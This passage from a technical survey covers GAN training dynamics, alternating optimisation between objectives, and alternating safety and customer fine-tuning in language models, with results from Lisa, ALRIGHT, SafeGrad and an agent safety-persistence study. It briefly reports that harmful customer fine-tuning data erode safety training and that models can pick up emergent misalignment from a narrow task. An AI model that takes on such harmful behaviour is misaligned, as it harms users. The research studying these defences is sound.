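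Their first measurement needs only gradients. They drew a straight line through weight space from the start of training to the best model found, and a little beyond it. At points along the line, they measured the cosine between the line's direction and the direction in which the two learners' gradients would jointly move the weights. If the end point only attracts, the gradients point toward it from both sides, so the cosine changes sign there. If the learners only rotate around the end point, the gradients are perpendicular to the line except close to the end point, where the cosine shows a bump because the line slightly misses the true centre.

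Every combination of loss and data set showed a bump. The image GANs also showed a sign change, which suggests rotation with damping. On CIFAR-10 the cosines were at most a few thousandths, so this evidence would be weak by itself. But Berard and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the end points. The imaginary parts were large, which indicates rotation directly, and the real parts mostly had the sign that indicates attraction. A later paper on training methods for GANs, *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025), also describes lightly damped rotation as common in adversarial training.

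These results describe the gradients near the end of training and do not show that the networks cycled. The reported runs used extragradient methods, which damp rotation. On the Gaussian data, ordinary gradient descent gave unstable results.

Berard and colleagues then found that the end points were not even local Nash equilibria, where neither network can improve by making a small change of its own. The generator always ended at a saddle point of its loss, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator did too.

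If the discriminator had stayed fixed, the generator could have lowered its loss by moving along one of the downward directions. But the discriminator responds to the generator's moves, and this can keep the generator near the equilibrium. In the two-learner test, if the generator by itself moves away from the equilibrium at a rate of 1 (p = −1), the discriminator returns at a rate of 3 (q = 3), and the interaction terms are a = 3 and b = −3, then the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2.24i and the pair spirals inward. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to stop it from rolling off.

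The resulting models generated good images, so a GAN may not need to reach a Nash equilibrium to be useful. Stability can also depend on both the generator and the discriminator continuing to train. Freezing the discriminator and training the generator further could move the generator away from a point that looked settled.

### Games hidden behind a network

Neural networks add another difficulty, because a network can only change its weights, which affect the probabilities in complicated ways, while the players in matching pennies could change their probabilities directly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies zero-sum games of this kind. Each player's weights pass through a smooth function, whose output is that player's strategy in a simple game.

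When the hidden game has two actions per player, as matching pennies does, each player's weights, however many there are, can only move back and forth along a single curve, the path on which the probability of heads rises most steeply. In continuous time, the motion is periodic if both curves pass through the equilibrium probabilities and neither player starts where the gradient of that probability is zero. For hidden games with more actions, Flokas and colleagues prove Poincaré recurrence for some functions, including the S-shaped sigmoid common in neural networks. When both players update simultaneously in steps of finite size, players in the sigmoid games cannot reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

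In the two-action game, the time-averaged probabilities still converge to the equilibrium, but a network with averaged weights does not necessarily produce those probabilities.

Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game. Suppose that in matching pennies, Odd's network can't go above 40 percent heads without first passing through worse settings, and Even's can't go below 20 percent. Even wins when the pennies match, and Odd shows mostly tails, so training moves Even down to 20 percent heads. Odd wins when the pennies differ, so training moves Odd up to 40 percent. Both gradients are now zero and training stops. Even wins 0.12 of a penny per round on average, although Odd could win 0.6 by always showing heads. Flokas and colleagues prove that such false equilibria can attract a whole region of starting points, so they aren't limited to rare initialisations. A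 flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that two networks have reached a good balance.

Very wide networks can avoid these traps under stronger conditions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that alternating steps reach a Nash equilibrium with high probability from a random start. Each player must have a two-layer network and a loss that is strongly bowl-shaped in its own outputs, which provides damping. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data needs about a thousand times the width. This makes the result hard to apply to ordinary image GANs.

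### What finite steps add

Most of these results assume steps so small that training follows a smooth path. In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) worked out the effect of larger steps by looking for another smooth path that matches the actual steps more closely. They call the difference between the small-step path and the actual steps discretisation drift, although it need not carry training in one direction.

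For a single model with loss L and step size h, gradient descent behaves approximately as if the loss were

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term favours flat regions, where gradients are small. In a zero-sum game with simultaneous steps, each learner behaves as if it were minimising

own loss + (h/4)‖own gradient‖² − (h/4)‖opponent's gradient‖²

The last term rewards each learner for making its opponent's gradient larger. With alternating steps of equal size, the learner that moves first keeps the same loss. For the learner that moves second, the term's sign changes from minus to plus, so that learner tends to make its opponent's gradient smaller.

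This explains the behaviour of the Dirac-GAN, where the discriminator's gradient is θ and the generator's is ψ, up to sign. With simultaneous steps, the last term pushes both θ and ψ away from zero, so the path spirals outward. With alternating steps, the term pushes the parameter updated first away from zero and pulls the other toward zero equally strongly, so on average the orbit neither grows nor shrinks.

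The order of updates can therefore determine whether a game is stable. In an example from Rosca and colleagues, two learners have a rotating interaction of strength 1 and much weaker forces of strength 0.09 on their own parameters. With a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverge and alternating ones converge. This result holds even though the paper's description and its printed equations disagree about the weak forces. The paper describes the ideal motion as convergent, which requires both forces to point inward, but the equations have one pointing outward. If both point inward, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.2 percent per simultaneous step and shrinks by 1.8 percent per alternating round. If one points outward, the growth is 2 percent and the shrinkage is 0.016 percent.

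Alternation can do harm even when both learners share one loss. Rosca and colleagues split a digit classifier into the layers near the input and the layers near the output, and updated the two halves in turn. Their formula predicts that, under alternation, the second half will tend to increase the first half's gradient. In the experiment, gradients were larger and training was less stable than with simultaneous updates. Both halves have the same goal, so the conflict comes only from the size of the steps.

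They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent and a zero-sum loss. Alternating updates gave much better images than simultaneous ones. When they added penalties that cancelled the opponent terms, simultaneous training reached the same peak quality as Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, but took longer and varied more between runs. With alternating updates, cancelling both terms could make the results worse, presumably because one of them was already helping.

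The order of updates made little difference with the non-saturating loss, so the advantage of alternating depends on the game as well as the step size. A developer would have to test it for each pair of losses.

### GANs since 2025

GANs became less popular than other image generators partly because they had a reputation for unstable training. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the many tricks in older GANs with a better loss in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. R3GAN, their model, uses a "relativistic" loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone. This makes it harder for the generator to fool the discriminator while ignoring whole categories of images, a failure called mode dropping.

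The relativistic loss does not prevent rotation. Huang and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, training with this loss can fail to converge, for instance when the data are close to a single point. With a penalty on the discriminator's slope at either real or generated images, training converges if it starts near the equilibrium, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

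In practice one penalty was not enough. The test data contained 1,000 kinds of image, each made of three handwritten digits, and training gave these results:

| Loss | Where the penalty applies | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | Real and generated images | 1,000 |
| Original | Real and generated images | 693 |
| Relativistic | Real images only | Training diverged |
| Original | Real images only | Training diverged |

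Varying the strength of the single penalty from 0.1 to 100 did not stop training with the relativistic loss from failing. The theorem still holds, but applies only near the equilibrium, and training starts far from it. Early on, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty at real images does little to control the discriminator's slope at the generated ones, which exploded in the failed runs.

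Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN for faces. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. In short training runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Removing its tricks raised the score to 12.46, the new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and a more modern network lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the network, although Huang and colleagues credit the stable loss with making the new design possible. After full training, the resulting model, R3GAN, scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels.

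These scores do not show that the generator's final weights had converged. R3GAN's training settings include an exponential moving average, a standard technique for generating images from a running average of the generator's recent weights. This averaging can smooth out small, ongoing oscillations.

Larger GANs brought the instability back. Hyun, Lee and Heo (*Scalable GANs with Transformers*, 2025) used a similar loss with both penalties and found that simply enlarging the networks often made training diverge. A wider network changes its output more at each step, so they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the width. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

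Rotation may not be the only cause of such failures. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GAN training diverged on a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They attribute this partly to drift. A generator turns random noise into images, and infinitely many ways of matching noise to images produce the same overall distribution. The usual loss is the same for all of them, so the generator can keep shifting from one to another.

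Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between each noise input and the resulting image, which favours one particular matching of noise to images, and reduced its weight during training. In a small one-dimensional test, models with different random starts learned the same matching, while ordinary GANs learned different ones. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the method reached an FID of 2.38, and 1.94 with a much deeper network. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reached 1.29 with a generator based on a different principle.

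## One model trained in turns on two datasets

A single model that alternates between two datasets has no opponent to respond to, so its training usually settles into a repeating swing. The earlier one-weight example shows how large the swing is. Let the weight be w, the helpfulness loss ½(w − 1)² and the refusal loss ½(w + 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each step again moves w a tenth of the way to the current objective's minimum, so after a turn of K steps, a fraction p = 0.9ᴷ of the starting distance remains.

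Suppose a refusal turn has just ended at w = −a. The next helpfulness turn starts at a distance of 1 + a from its best point and ends at w = 1 − p(1 + a). Once the swing has settled, this end point must be a, by symmetry, which gives

a = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

| Steps per turn | Weight at the ends of turns | Average of the two losses there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 | ±0.48 | 0.62 |
| 50 | ±0.99 | 0.99 |

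The best possible average is 0.5, at w = 0, so a developer who stops after a fifty-step turn gets a model almost twice as bad as the best compromise. From any other start, the difference from the settled swing is multiplied by p² each round. Removing 99 percent of it takes about 22 rounds with one-step turns and one round with fifty-step turns.

If one objective gets more steps than the other, the range that w cycles through shifts toward that objective. With one step on helpfulness for every nine on refusals, w moves between about −0.69 and −0.88. Turns of 10 and 90 steps have the same ratio, but w then moves between 0.30 and −1.00. In both cases w averages exactly −0.8 over a round, which is the compromise that weights each objective by its share of the steps. The averages match because the steps in a round must sum to zero once the cycle has settled.

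Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, describes the same behaviour for any number of losses that training visits in a fixed order. With a small constant step size, the weights after the first update of each round typically converge to one point, the weights after the second update to another, and so on. The distance between these points is roughly proportional to the step size. Reducing the step size toward zero brings the points together but slows the last part of training, so practitioners often stop reducing it once the distance is too small to matter. They can also alternate at first and gradually move to updating on all the losses at once.

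### Why one model does not circle

Consider a round of K₁ steps on loss L₁ and K₂ steps on loss L₂. If the steps are small and the turns short, the weights barely move during the round, so the gradients barely change. The round then moves the weights by about

−η(K₁∇L₁ + K₂∇L₂)

which is a gradient step on the weighted sum K₁L₁ + K₂L₂. This sum falls with every round, which rules out a cycle. The approximation is slightly wrong because the later gradients in a round come from weights that have already moved. Bertsekas shows that this error in the gradient is proportional to the step size.

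For two quadratic losses, even long turns cause no rotation. A step on loss Lᵢ multiplies the deviation from that loss's best point by I − ηHᵢ, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. If η is small enough, a whole turn multiplies the deviation by a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. A round applies two such matrices, and their product always has real, positive eigenvalues. With three or more objectives the eigenvalues can be complex, so the path may rotate, but it still spirals inward if every loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks are not quadratic, so only the argument about short turns applies to them directly.

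Long turns can also shift the midpoint of the swing. Suppose the refusal loss is four times as steep, 2(w + 1)². The sum of the two losses is then lowest at w = −0.6. The midpoint is about −0.65 with one-step turns, −0.34 with ten-step turns and almost 0 with fifty-step turns. A long turn reaches its objective's best point whether the loss is steep or shallow, so the steeper loss no longer has extra influence.

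A similar bias occurs in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. *FedSplit* (2020) shows that if each device takes more than one step between averages, training generally converges to a point that does not minimise the joint loss. For quadratic losses, *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) finds that this point depends mainly on η(k − 1), where η is the step size and k is the number of steps between averages. There is no bias when k = 1, and a developer who uses more steps can reduce the bias by lowering η.

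### When each turn runs to completion

If each turn continues until the model has solved the current task, many settings of the weights may solve it, and training tends to reach one near its starting point. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) analyses linear classifiers in which each task has a convex set of solutions. Solving a task moves the weights to the nearest point in its set, which is called a projection. Mathematicians have studied alternating projections for decades, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the sets share a point.

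If one set of weights can fit both datasets, repeated turns reduce forgetting. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove this in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* for linear models with enough parameters to fit every task at once. If T tasks take turns in a fixed order, forgetting after k turns is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k, where d is the number of parameters. For large models, 1/√k is the smaller term, so a hundred times as many turns reduces the bound tenfold. The weights can still approach a joint solution arbitrarily slowly. For tasks in random order, *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves a forgetting rate that does not depend on d.

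If the sets do not meet, the model cannot solve both tasks. The classical result, from Cheney and Goldstein (1959), concerns alternating projections between two closed convex sets. They showed that a point left unchanged by a full round of projections must be a point of one set nearest to the other, as Censor and Zaknoon (2018) recount in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*. If training converges, it therefore ends up alternating between two nearest points, one in each set. Convergence is guaranteed if one of the sets is compact, which for a model with finitely many weights means closed and bounded.

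For example, suppose a model with two weights answers well enough when the weights are anywhere in a disc of radius 1 around (2, 0), and refuses well enough anywhere in a disc of the same size around (−2, 0). If every turn is trained to completion, any starting point leads to a permanent swing between (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The swing is as large as the gap between the discs, and extra training within each turn does not reduce it.

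Censor and Zaknoon also review results for more than two sets. In 1967 Gubin, Polyak and Raik showed that projections in a fixed order approach a cycle with one point in each set, provided at least one set is bounded. In 1983 Censor, Eggermont and Gordon studied systems of linear equations with no common solution, and moved only a fraction of the way toward each projection. As that fraction shrinks toward zero, the cycle contracts to a least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared distances to the sets. Shortening the turns has the same effect in the one-weight example.

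With two sets, we can also calculate the compromise from the two end points of the swing. Wang and Bauschke (2010), in *Compositions and Averages of Two Resolvents*, prove that a weighted average of these points minimises the sum of squared distances to the two sets, weighted correspondingly. In the disc example, the equal-weight compromise is the midpoint, (0, 0). This suggests averaging the models saved at the ends of two successive turns.

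The proof requires convex sets, though, and neural networks rarely have them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging models did not mitigate forgetting, even when there were only two. Those models came from ordinary training stages, not from training that had settled into a cycle between two datasets, so the result doesn't rule out that averaging over short turns could work.

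It is hard to know in advance which case applies to a language model. A model with billions of weights may well be able to fit both a fixed set of safety examples and a customer's ordinary data. It cannot fit both if the customer's data contain full answers to requests that are refused in the safety examples.

### Supervised and preference training in turns

Two experiments from 2024 tested alternation on language models that are now old and small. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, combined two common kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

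−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where σ is the sigmoid function and π₀ is the reference model. The loss falls when the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does.

Developers usually finish one stage before starting the other. Fernando and colleagues prove that this can leave a model permanently worse than the best compromise. Their example is a model with one weight, θ, whose DPO loss always falls as θ decreases and whose SFT loss always falls as θ increases. When the two losses are weighted equally, the best compromise is θ = −5. If DPO comes first, it pushes θ far below this point. An equally long SFT stage then pushes θ above 0, where the average loss is at least 0.25 higher than at the compromise. Longer stages do not help, because the second stage minimizes only the SFT loss, even when this raises the DPO loss. The two datasets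 contain different prompts, so the conflict comes from the shared weight and not from contradictory labels.

The obvious remedy is to train on the sum of the two losses, but computing both gradients in one step takes much more memory than alternating between them. In ALRIGHT, the first of two methods that Fernando and colleagues propose, each update uses DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise, so the average update follows the gradient of λ · DPO loss + (1 − λ) · SFT loss. Turns are short unless λ is close to 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, they last two steps on average.

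Fernando and colleagues prove that this weighted loss approaches its best value at ALRIGHT's last iterate. After T updates, the expected gap is at most proportional to (log T)/√T, so going from 100 to 10,000 updates makes the bound about five times smaller. The swing vanishes as T grows because the step size is proportional to 1/√T. The proof assumes that both losses are convex, as they are when training changes only the model's output layer. It does not cover the experiments, which trained small matrices added inside the network.

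The second method, MAXRIGHT, chooses the objective that is doing worse. It compares

λ · (DPO loss − best DPO loss) and (1 − λ) · (SFT loss − best SFT loss)

and trains on whichever is larger. The developer has to estimate the two best losses beforehand by training on each objective alone. There is no convergence proof for this method.

Evaluating both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, so one version of the method compares them only every k steps. Between comparisons, it updates its record of the loss it is training on but not of the other loss, which may be getting worse. When Fernando and colleagues set k to 1,000 on Pythia-1B, a model with one billion weights, training oscillated widely and ended far from the intended balance. With k = 1, it stayed close to that balance. Old measurements cause this forced swing, and more frequent comparisons reduce it.

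In the main Pythia experiments, DPO followed by SFT produced models biased toward SFT even when DPO had five times as much training. ALRIGHT produced models that balanced the two objectives more evenly, and MAXRIGHT came closest to the lowest values of both losses. Training on the sum of the losses matched the new methods closely in quality but increased running time by more than 50 percent.

The same team also trained Llama 3 8B. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also measured win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. The three figures in each cell are for λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or the matching division of training time.

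| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Sum of both losses | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

On MMLU, ALRIGHT is slightly worse than sequential training at λ = 0.5, and MAXRIGHT is worse at λ = 0.25. The table therefore does not support Fernando and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently beat the others on this benchmark.

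The difference in win rate is large, but it may partly reflect the style of the answers. The sequentially trained Llama model began its answer about what goes in a tackle box with "Lures for fish. And stuff," even though its training had ended with the preference stage. The models trained on both objectives throughout gave longer, tidier answers, much like the GPT-4 answers in the SFT data, and a GPT-4 judge probably rates that style higher. The result is good evidence that the sequentially trained models had lost what the first stage taught, but weaker evidence that alternation satisfies human preferences better.

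### Safety data in turns with customer data

The other experiment led to Lisa, the defence against harmful customer data mentioned earlier. Huang and colleagues first tried simply alternating training between safety data and customer data, which they call bi-state optimisation.

They first trained Llama 2 7B to answer safely. Of the 5,000 examples in the customer's data, 90% were film reviews to classify as positive or negative and 10% were harmful. Fine-tuning on the customer's data alone led to a harmful score of 51.6, meaning that an automatic moderation model flagged 51.6% of the answers to new malicious requests as unsafe.

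The score was 37.3 with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps per round, 46.0 with 500 of each, and 48.4 with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps. A repeat of the last setting elsewhere in the paper scored 49.0, so small differences between these scores mean little.

These figures do not show how turn length affects training, because every round has 1,000 steps and only the split between the two datasets changes. In the one-weight example, changing the split moves the compromise, so giving safety a smaller share would make the model less safe even without any swing.

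Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to "excess drift", their term for the distance between the weights at the ends of successive turns. This distance measures the size of a swing, not movement in one direction. In the runs with 100 safety steps per round, it was still considerable after 20,000 steps, or 20 rounds, which suggests that switching between the datasets keeps the weights swinging.

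But the climbing loss on safety data suggests drift, possibly a temporary one from a safe starting model toward a lopsided compromise. The one-weight model drifts this way if it starts at the best point for refusals and then takes nine helpfulness steps for each refusal step. Its refusal loss rises from 0 to about 1.6 and then levels off, apart from the swing. So both processes seem to be involved, and the reported runs don't separate them. A direct test would compare turns of 100 and 900 steps with turns of 1 and 9. If the harmful score stayed near 48, the cause would be the weighting. If it fell, long turns would be at least partly responsible.

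### What the proximal term changes

Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving away from the weights at which the current turn began. If f is the safety loss and h the customer loss, the two turns minimise

safety turn: f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − previous customer weights‖²

customer turn: h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − previous safety weights‖²

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model, this one does not permanently tie the model to its starting point.

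In the one-weight example, suppose each turn continues until it has minimised its penalised loss. A helpfulness turn that starts at −a then ends at (1 − ρa)/(1 + ρ). Setting this equal to a gives

a = 1/(1 + 2ρ)

Without the penalty, the swing reaches ±1. It shrinks to ±0.33 at ρ = 1 and to ±0.05 at ρ = 9. One-step turns with a step size of 0.1 produce the same swing as ρ = 9, because in both cases each turn closes a tenth of the distance to the current objective's best point. A strong proximal penalty therefore has the same effect as shortening the turns.

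However, the penalty can also change the weighting of the two datasets. If both penalised turns run to convergence, the number of steps in each, whether 100 or 900, no longer matters. In the one-weight example, the swing is centred on the equal-weight compromise either way. Lisa may therefore make the model safer partly by giving safety more influence than its share of the steps.

Harmful scores on the film-review task are consistent with this explanation:

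| Safety / customer steps per round | Plain alternation | Lisa, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

The proximal term lowers every score and halves the spread between the top and bottom rows, from 11.1 points to 5.6. At 100 and 900 steps, raising ρ to 10 reduced the harmful score further, to 36.3. Accuracy on the customer's task was 94.5 percent, compared with 95.4 percent without the proximal term.

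A third possible reason is that the penalty slows the model's departure from its safe starting point. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the safety data, the harmful score, averaged over several shares of harmful data, fell from Lisa's 39.6 to 32.5. Accuracy also fell, from 94.8 to 87.0 percent. Penalising distance from the original safe model throughout training gave an average harmful score of 42.9 and an accuracy of 18 percent. Letting the reference point move was evidently important for learning the customer's task.

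Lisa's effect on accuracy also varied with the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lisa lowered Llama 2's harmful score from 48.0 to 36.8 compared with plain alternation, but it also lowered accuracy from 23.0 to 17.9 percent. With Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 23.4 to 28.0 percent. Lisa took about 5 percent longer to run than plain alternation.

### Checking the convergence theorem

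Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that Lisa converges. It assumes that each turn exactly minimises its penalised loss and that ρ is larger than L, a bound on how fast the gradients change. There are also technical conditions on the shape of the losses and on the sequence of weights. The theorem says that

‖∇f(w̃) + ∇h(w)‖ → 0

where w̃ stands for the weights at the end of a safety turn and w for those at the end of the following customer turn. If w̃ and w were the same, this would be the condition for a compromise. But they are different points, so a permanent swing can satisfy the theorem.

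In the one-weight example, let f be the refusal loss and h the helpfulness loss, with ρ = 2. The theorem applies because L = 1. The weight settles into a swing between w̃ = −0.2 and w = 0.2. The refusal gradient at w̃ is 0.8 and the helpfulness gradient at w is −0.8, so their sum is zero even though the model keeps moving back and forth. At the final weight, w = 0.2, the two gradients add up to 0.4.

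The appendix contains the reason. Because each customer turn minimises its penalised loss, it satisfies

∇h(w) + ρ(w − w̃) = 0

The two end points can therefore coincide only where the gradient of the customer's objective, ∇h(w), is zero. If the objectives really conflict, the swing persists for every finite ρ. The proof shows that w changes less and less from one round to the next, which can happen even if the swing within each round continues. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the limit a stationary point of the combined loss, and in one formula they evaluate both gradients at w.

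Their equations do imply a weaker result. In the limit, the combined gradient at the final weights is at most (L/ρ)‖∇h(w)‖, so a larger ρ brings the model closer to a true compromise. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues plotted the combined gradient at a single set of weights and found that it approached zero when ρ was large enough. Under plain alternation, it fell at first and then rose.

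They also argue that the proximal term is necessary because their bound becomes infinite as ρ falls to L. This does not follow, since an upper bound can be infinite while the quantity it limits stays small. In the one-weight example, training settles into a stable swing for any positive ρ, including values below L.

The proof does help to explain why Lisa does not circle. If each turn minimises its penalised loss, both turns lower the same quantity:

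f(w̃) + h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w̃ − w‖²

This amounts to training two copies of the model, one for each objective, joined by a spring. For convex losses, a result that Wang and Bauschke restate identifies the limit. The weights after the customer turn minimise

h(w) + min over u of [f(u) + (ρ/2)‖u − w‖²]

The customer's loss is evaluated at the final weights w, and the safety loss at nearby weights u, where the safety turn ended. A model deployed after a customer turn may therefore have a higher safety loss than it had at u. Ending on a safety turn would favor the safety loss instead, and if u and w are close enough, the choice of last turn is unimportant.

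### Mixing and alternating since 2025

Later work has mostly moved toward very short turns or joint updates. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies models that learn harmful behaviour from a narrow task and then show it well beyond that task. The best defence it tests is interleaving carefully selected safety examples with the customer's data. As little as 5 percent extra data gave good results. A KL penalty also reduced the harm but interfered with learning when the customer's task required large changes to the model.

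Another option is to edit the customer's gradient when it conflicts with the safety gradient, as Yi and colleagues do in SafeGrad. The usual form of gradient surgery removes the conflicting part. For example, if the customer's gradient is (2, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), the edited gradient is (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the safety gradient. A small descent step using the edited gradient leaves the safety loss almost unchanged.

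In their comparison, Lisa's harmful score averaged 32.8, rising from 13.1 to 44.5 as the share of harmful data increased. SafeGrad averaged 4.0, with almost the same accuracy on the customer's task. Lisa is therefore no longer a strong defence by 2025 standards. It is unclear how much of its weakness comes from alternation, because the two methods also differ in how they use the safety signal.

Chen and colleagues update a model on several preference losses at once, using a rule that limits conflict between the gradients and keeps to the developer's chosen weights. They prove that the method converges to Pareto-critical points, and in tests on summarisation and safety it gave better trade-offs than existing methods without a reward model.

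But *Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that training stagnates under strict rules that reject any update that worsens performance on one preference. Its method accepts a temporary loss on one preference if most of the others gain enough. This is risky for safety training, since the preference that loses could be the one against giving dangerous advice.

The training prompts may also be part of the problem. According to *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), many prompts allow a high reward on only one objective, however the model answers. Its method samples answers to find these prompts, then rewrites the prompts so that a good answer has to serve several objectives. Individual scores improved by 5 to 12.4 percent when the model was trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another, and the overall reward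 improved by 4.6 percent on average when it was trained on them together. In terms of alternating projections, the rewriting is meant to bring the sets closer together, which would shrink the swing at any turn length.

Most developers have not adopted alternation for their main training stages. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (late 2025) still described supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the industry standard for reasoning models. Some methods integrate the two stages more closely, but they have their own complications.

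## Helpfulness and safety trained one after the other

Many developers finish training on one objective before they start on the next, which amounts to alternation with very long turns. In the one-weight example, a fifty-step turn undid almost everything the previous turn had achieved, but in experiments on language models, the last stage often doesn't undo the earlier one. Safety training tends to survive later helpfulness training, and does so better than helpfulness survives later safety training.

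Bai and colleagues believed they were the first to study this trade-off explicitly. They gave crowdworkers two tasks. In one, workers asked a model for help with questions, documents or plans, and picked the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into misbehaving, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained on the helpfulness judgments did worse than chance at judging harm, presumably because they had learned to score fuller answers higher, and a fuller answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful. Bai and colleagues also found that policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into misbehaving.

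Two of the studies below use these judgments, which are now a public dataset called HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues mixed the two objectives, so they did not test training on one after the other.

### Safety first, then helpfulness

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) ran that test on agents, models that act through tools such as email or a hospital's records system. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on both safety and helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a patient needs more of the diabetes drug metformin, but the user does not say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

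Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Phi 4. Their developers had already trained them for safety, but on these tasks the models tended to act at the first opportunity, and their safety scores were only about 1.4 to 1.7. So Plaut had to make them safe before testing whether that safety would last.

Both stages used DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and keeps the model close to a reference model. In the sequential version, the model produced by one stage is both the starting point and the reference for the next.

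To measure what lasted, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

safety persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training completely reversed the safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. Safety persistence averaged 0.84, ranging from 0.64 to 1.05 across models. In the reverse order, helpfulness persistence averaged only 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how strongly DPO tied the model to its reference. Safety therefore outweighed helpfulness in both orders. The one-weight example can't produce this pattern if it starts midway between the two best points and the stages are equally long, because persistence is then at most one half in either order.

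The tie to the reference model does not explain the result, because it was equally strong during safety training, which changed the models much more. Plaut suggests that the objectives may overlap, so that a model trained for safety is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

Plaut also raises the possibility that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and is sceptical of it but has not ruled it out. The concern is serious because training that did nothing would give a safety persistence of exactly 1 and a helpfulness persistence of exactly 0, and the measured values are not far from those. The training did raise helpfulness and lower safety slightly. The original models also had less to gain in helpfulness, since they already scored about 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3.

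Across all the training sequences, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness. A straight line fits the results with R² = 0.77. Training on both objectives at once only produced another point on the same line.

However, the training data included better behaviour from GPT-5.1, which scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. Across the data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). An agent can do well on both by looking up missing information before it acts. The line therefore shows the trade-off these models reached with this kind of training, and the best possible compromise may lie well above it. There were also far fewer usable pairs for training on both objectives, which may be why it did no better.

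These results do not contradict earlier studies, cited by Plaut, in which further training weakened chatbots' refusals even when the new data were harmless. Those studies define safety as refusing harmful requests, whereas in ToolEmu it mostly means checking before acting, a habit that helpfulness training may be less likely to remove.

### Which preferences survive

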